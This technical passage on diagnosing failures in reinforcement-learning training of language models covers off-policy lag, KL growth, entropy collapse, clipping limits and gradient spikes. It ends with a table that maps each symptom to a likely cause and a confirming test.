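*MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) notes that small errors in weight synchronization, numerical precision or configuration can all cause stalled rewards or abnormal KL growth, often only after long training. The setup checks take minutes, so they should come before any new training run. If the setup is sound, the next step is to restart from a checkpoint saved before the failure and train on fresh answers. If that run also fails, old data is not the main cause.

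Varying the lag is a less reliable test. In *GAC*, training collapsed at around step 220 with a lag of 8, step 150 with a lag of 16 and step 130 with a lag of 32, which is consistent with older data being more harmful. But in Pan's faulty queue, a longer lag also meant more repetition. A lag of 8 would have repeated the first batch 9 times instead of 33, so the same pattern could have appeared even if the data's age did no harm.

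In *Rollout Correction*, a guide to verl, Li (2025) suggests warnings when the effective sample size falls below 30% of the batch or the KL exceeds 0.1 nats per token. A run's own first updates are a better reference, because normal values depend on answer length and on whether the weights cover tokens or whole answers. The KL metric compares μ with π or with the recomputed π_old, depending on a setting in verl.

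Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes runs in which entropy fell from about 0.4 to below 0.05, usually between steps 20 and 50, and all answers to a prompt became the same. Learning can also stop because every answer in a group gets the same reward, even if the answers differ. Measuring the share of such groups alongside entropy reveals this problem, which changing the clipping limits won't solve.

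Tightening the lower clipping limit is not always a safe response to an entropy problem. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model. The tighter limit held back the wrong-answer tokens that had drifted furthest, but it did not make training more stable. The paper links limits on unlikely tokens in wrong answers to rising entropy and collapse, so a sharp rise in entropy is also a warning sign.

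A gradient spike can come from a few answers or from many rare tokens. In Huang and colleagues' tool-use experiment, the run with truncated sequence weights had a brief spike just before it collapsed, at a lag of only two updates. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that tokens with probability below 0.2 produce a gradient about four times as large as that of all tokens together. The other tokens must therefore cancel most of it, and a small change in that balance could cause a spike. Verma attributes spikes in mixture-of-experts models to changes in routing, with about 10% of the chosen experts changing at each update. Saving the batch whenever the gradient norm jumps allows these explanations to be tested later.

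| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling effective sample size | π has moved too far from μ, or the trainer is repeating a batch | Count the distinct batches. If none repeats, generate a batch with the current weights and check that the value recovers |
| Rising KL between μ and π | Too much lag for the learning rate, a growing software gap, or a sampler that isn't receiving new weights | Copy the weights to the sampler and score a new batch with both systems. A KL that stays high points to software or a failed copy, and a KL that drops points to lag |
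| Shrinking ratios on tokens with negative advantage | Training keeps pushing down old wrong answers | Restart from an earlier checkpoint and mask the tokens after the first very small ratio. In a control run, mask equally many tokens from other wrong answers |
| Falling entropy | The upper clipping limit blocks rare tokens, or the lower limit allows too many decreases | Sort blocked and allowed updates by token probability and sign of advantage, then change only the suspected limit in a short run |
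| Gradient spikes | A few heavily weighted answers, rare tokens, or changes in expert routing | Recompute the saved batch's gradient without the heaviest answers, then without the rarest tokens, then with the sampler's expert choices |
| Clip fraction of exactly zero | The denominator comes from the trainer's current weights | Recompute the ratios with the sampler's recorded probabilities. If many fall outside the interval, the clip was inactive |
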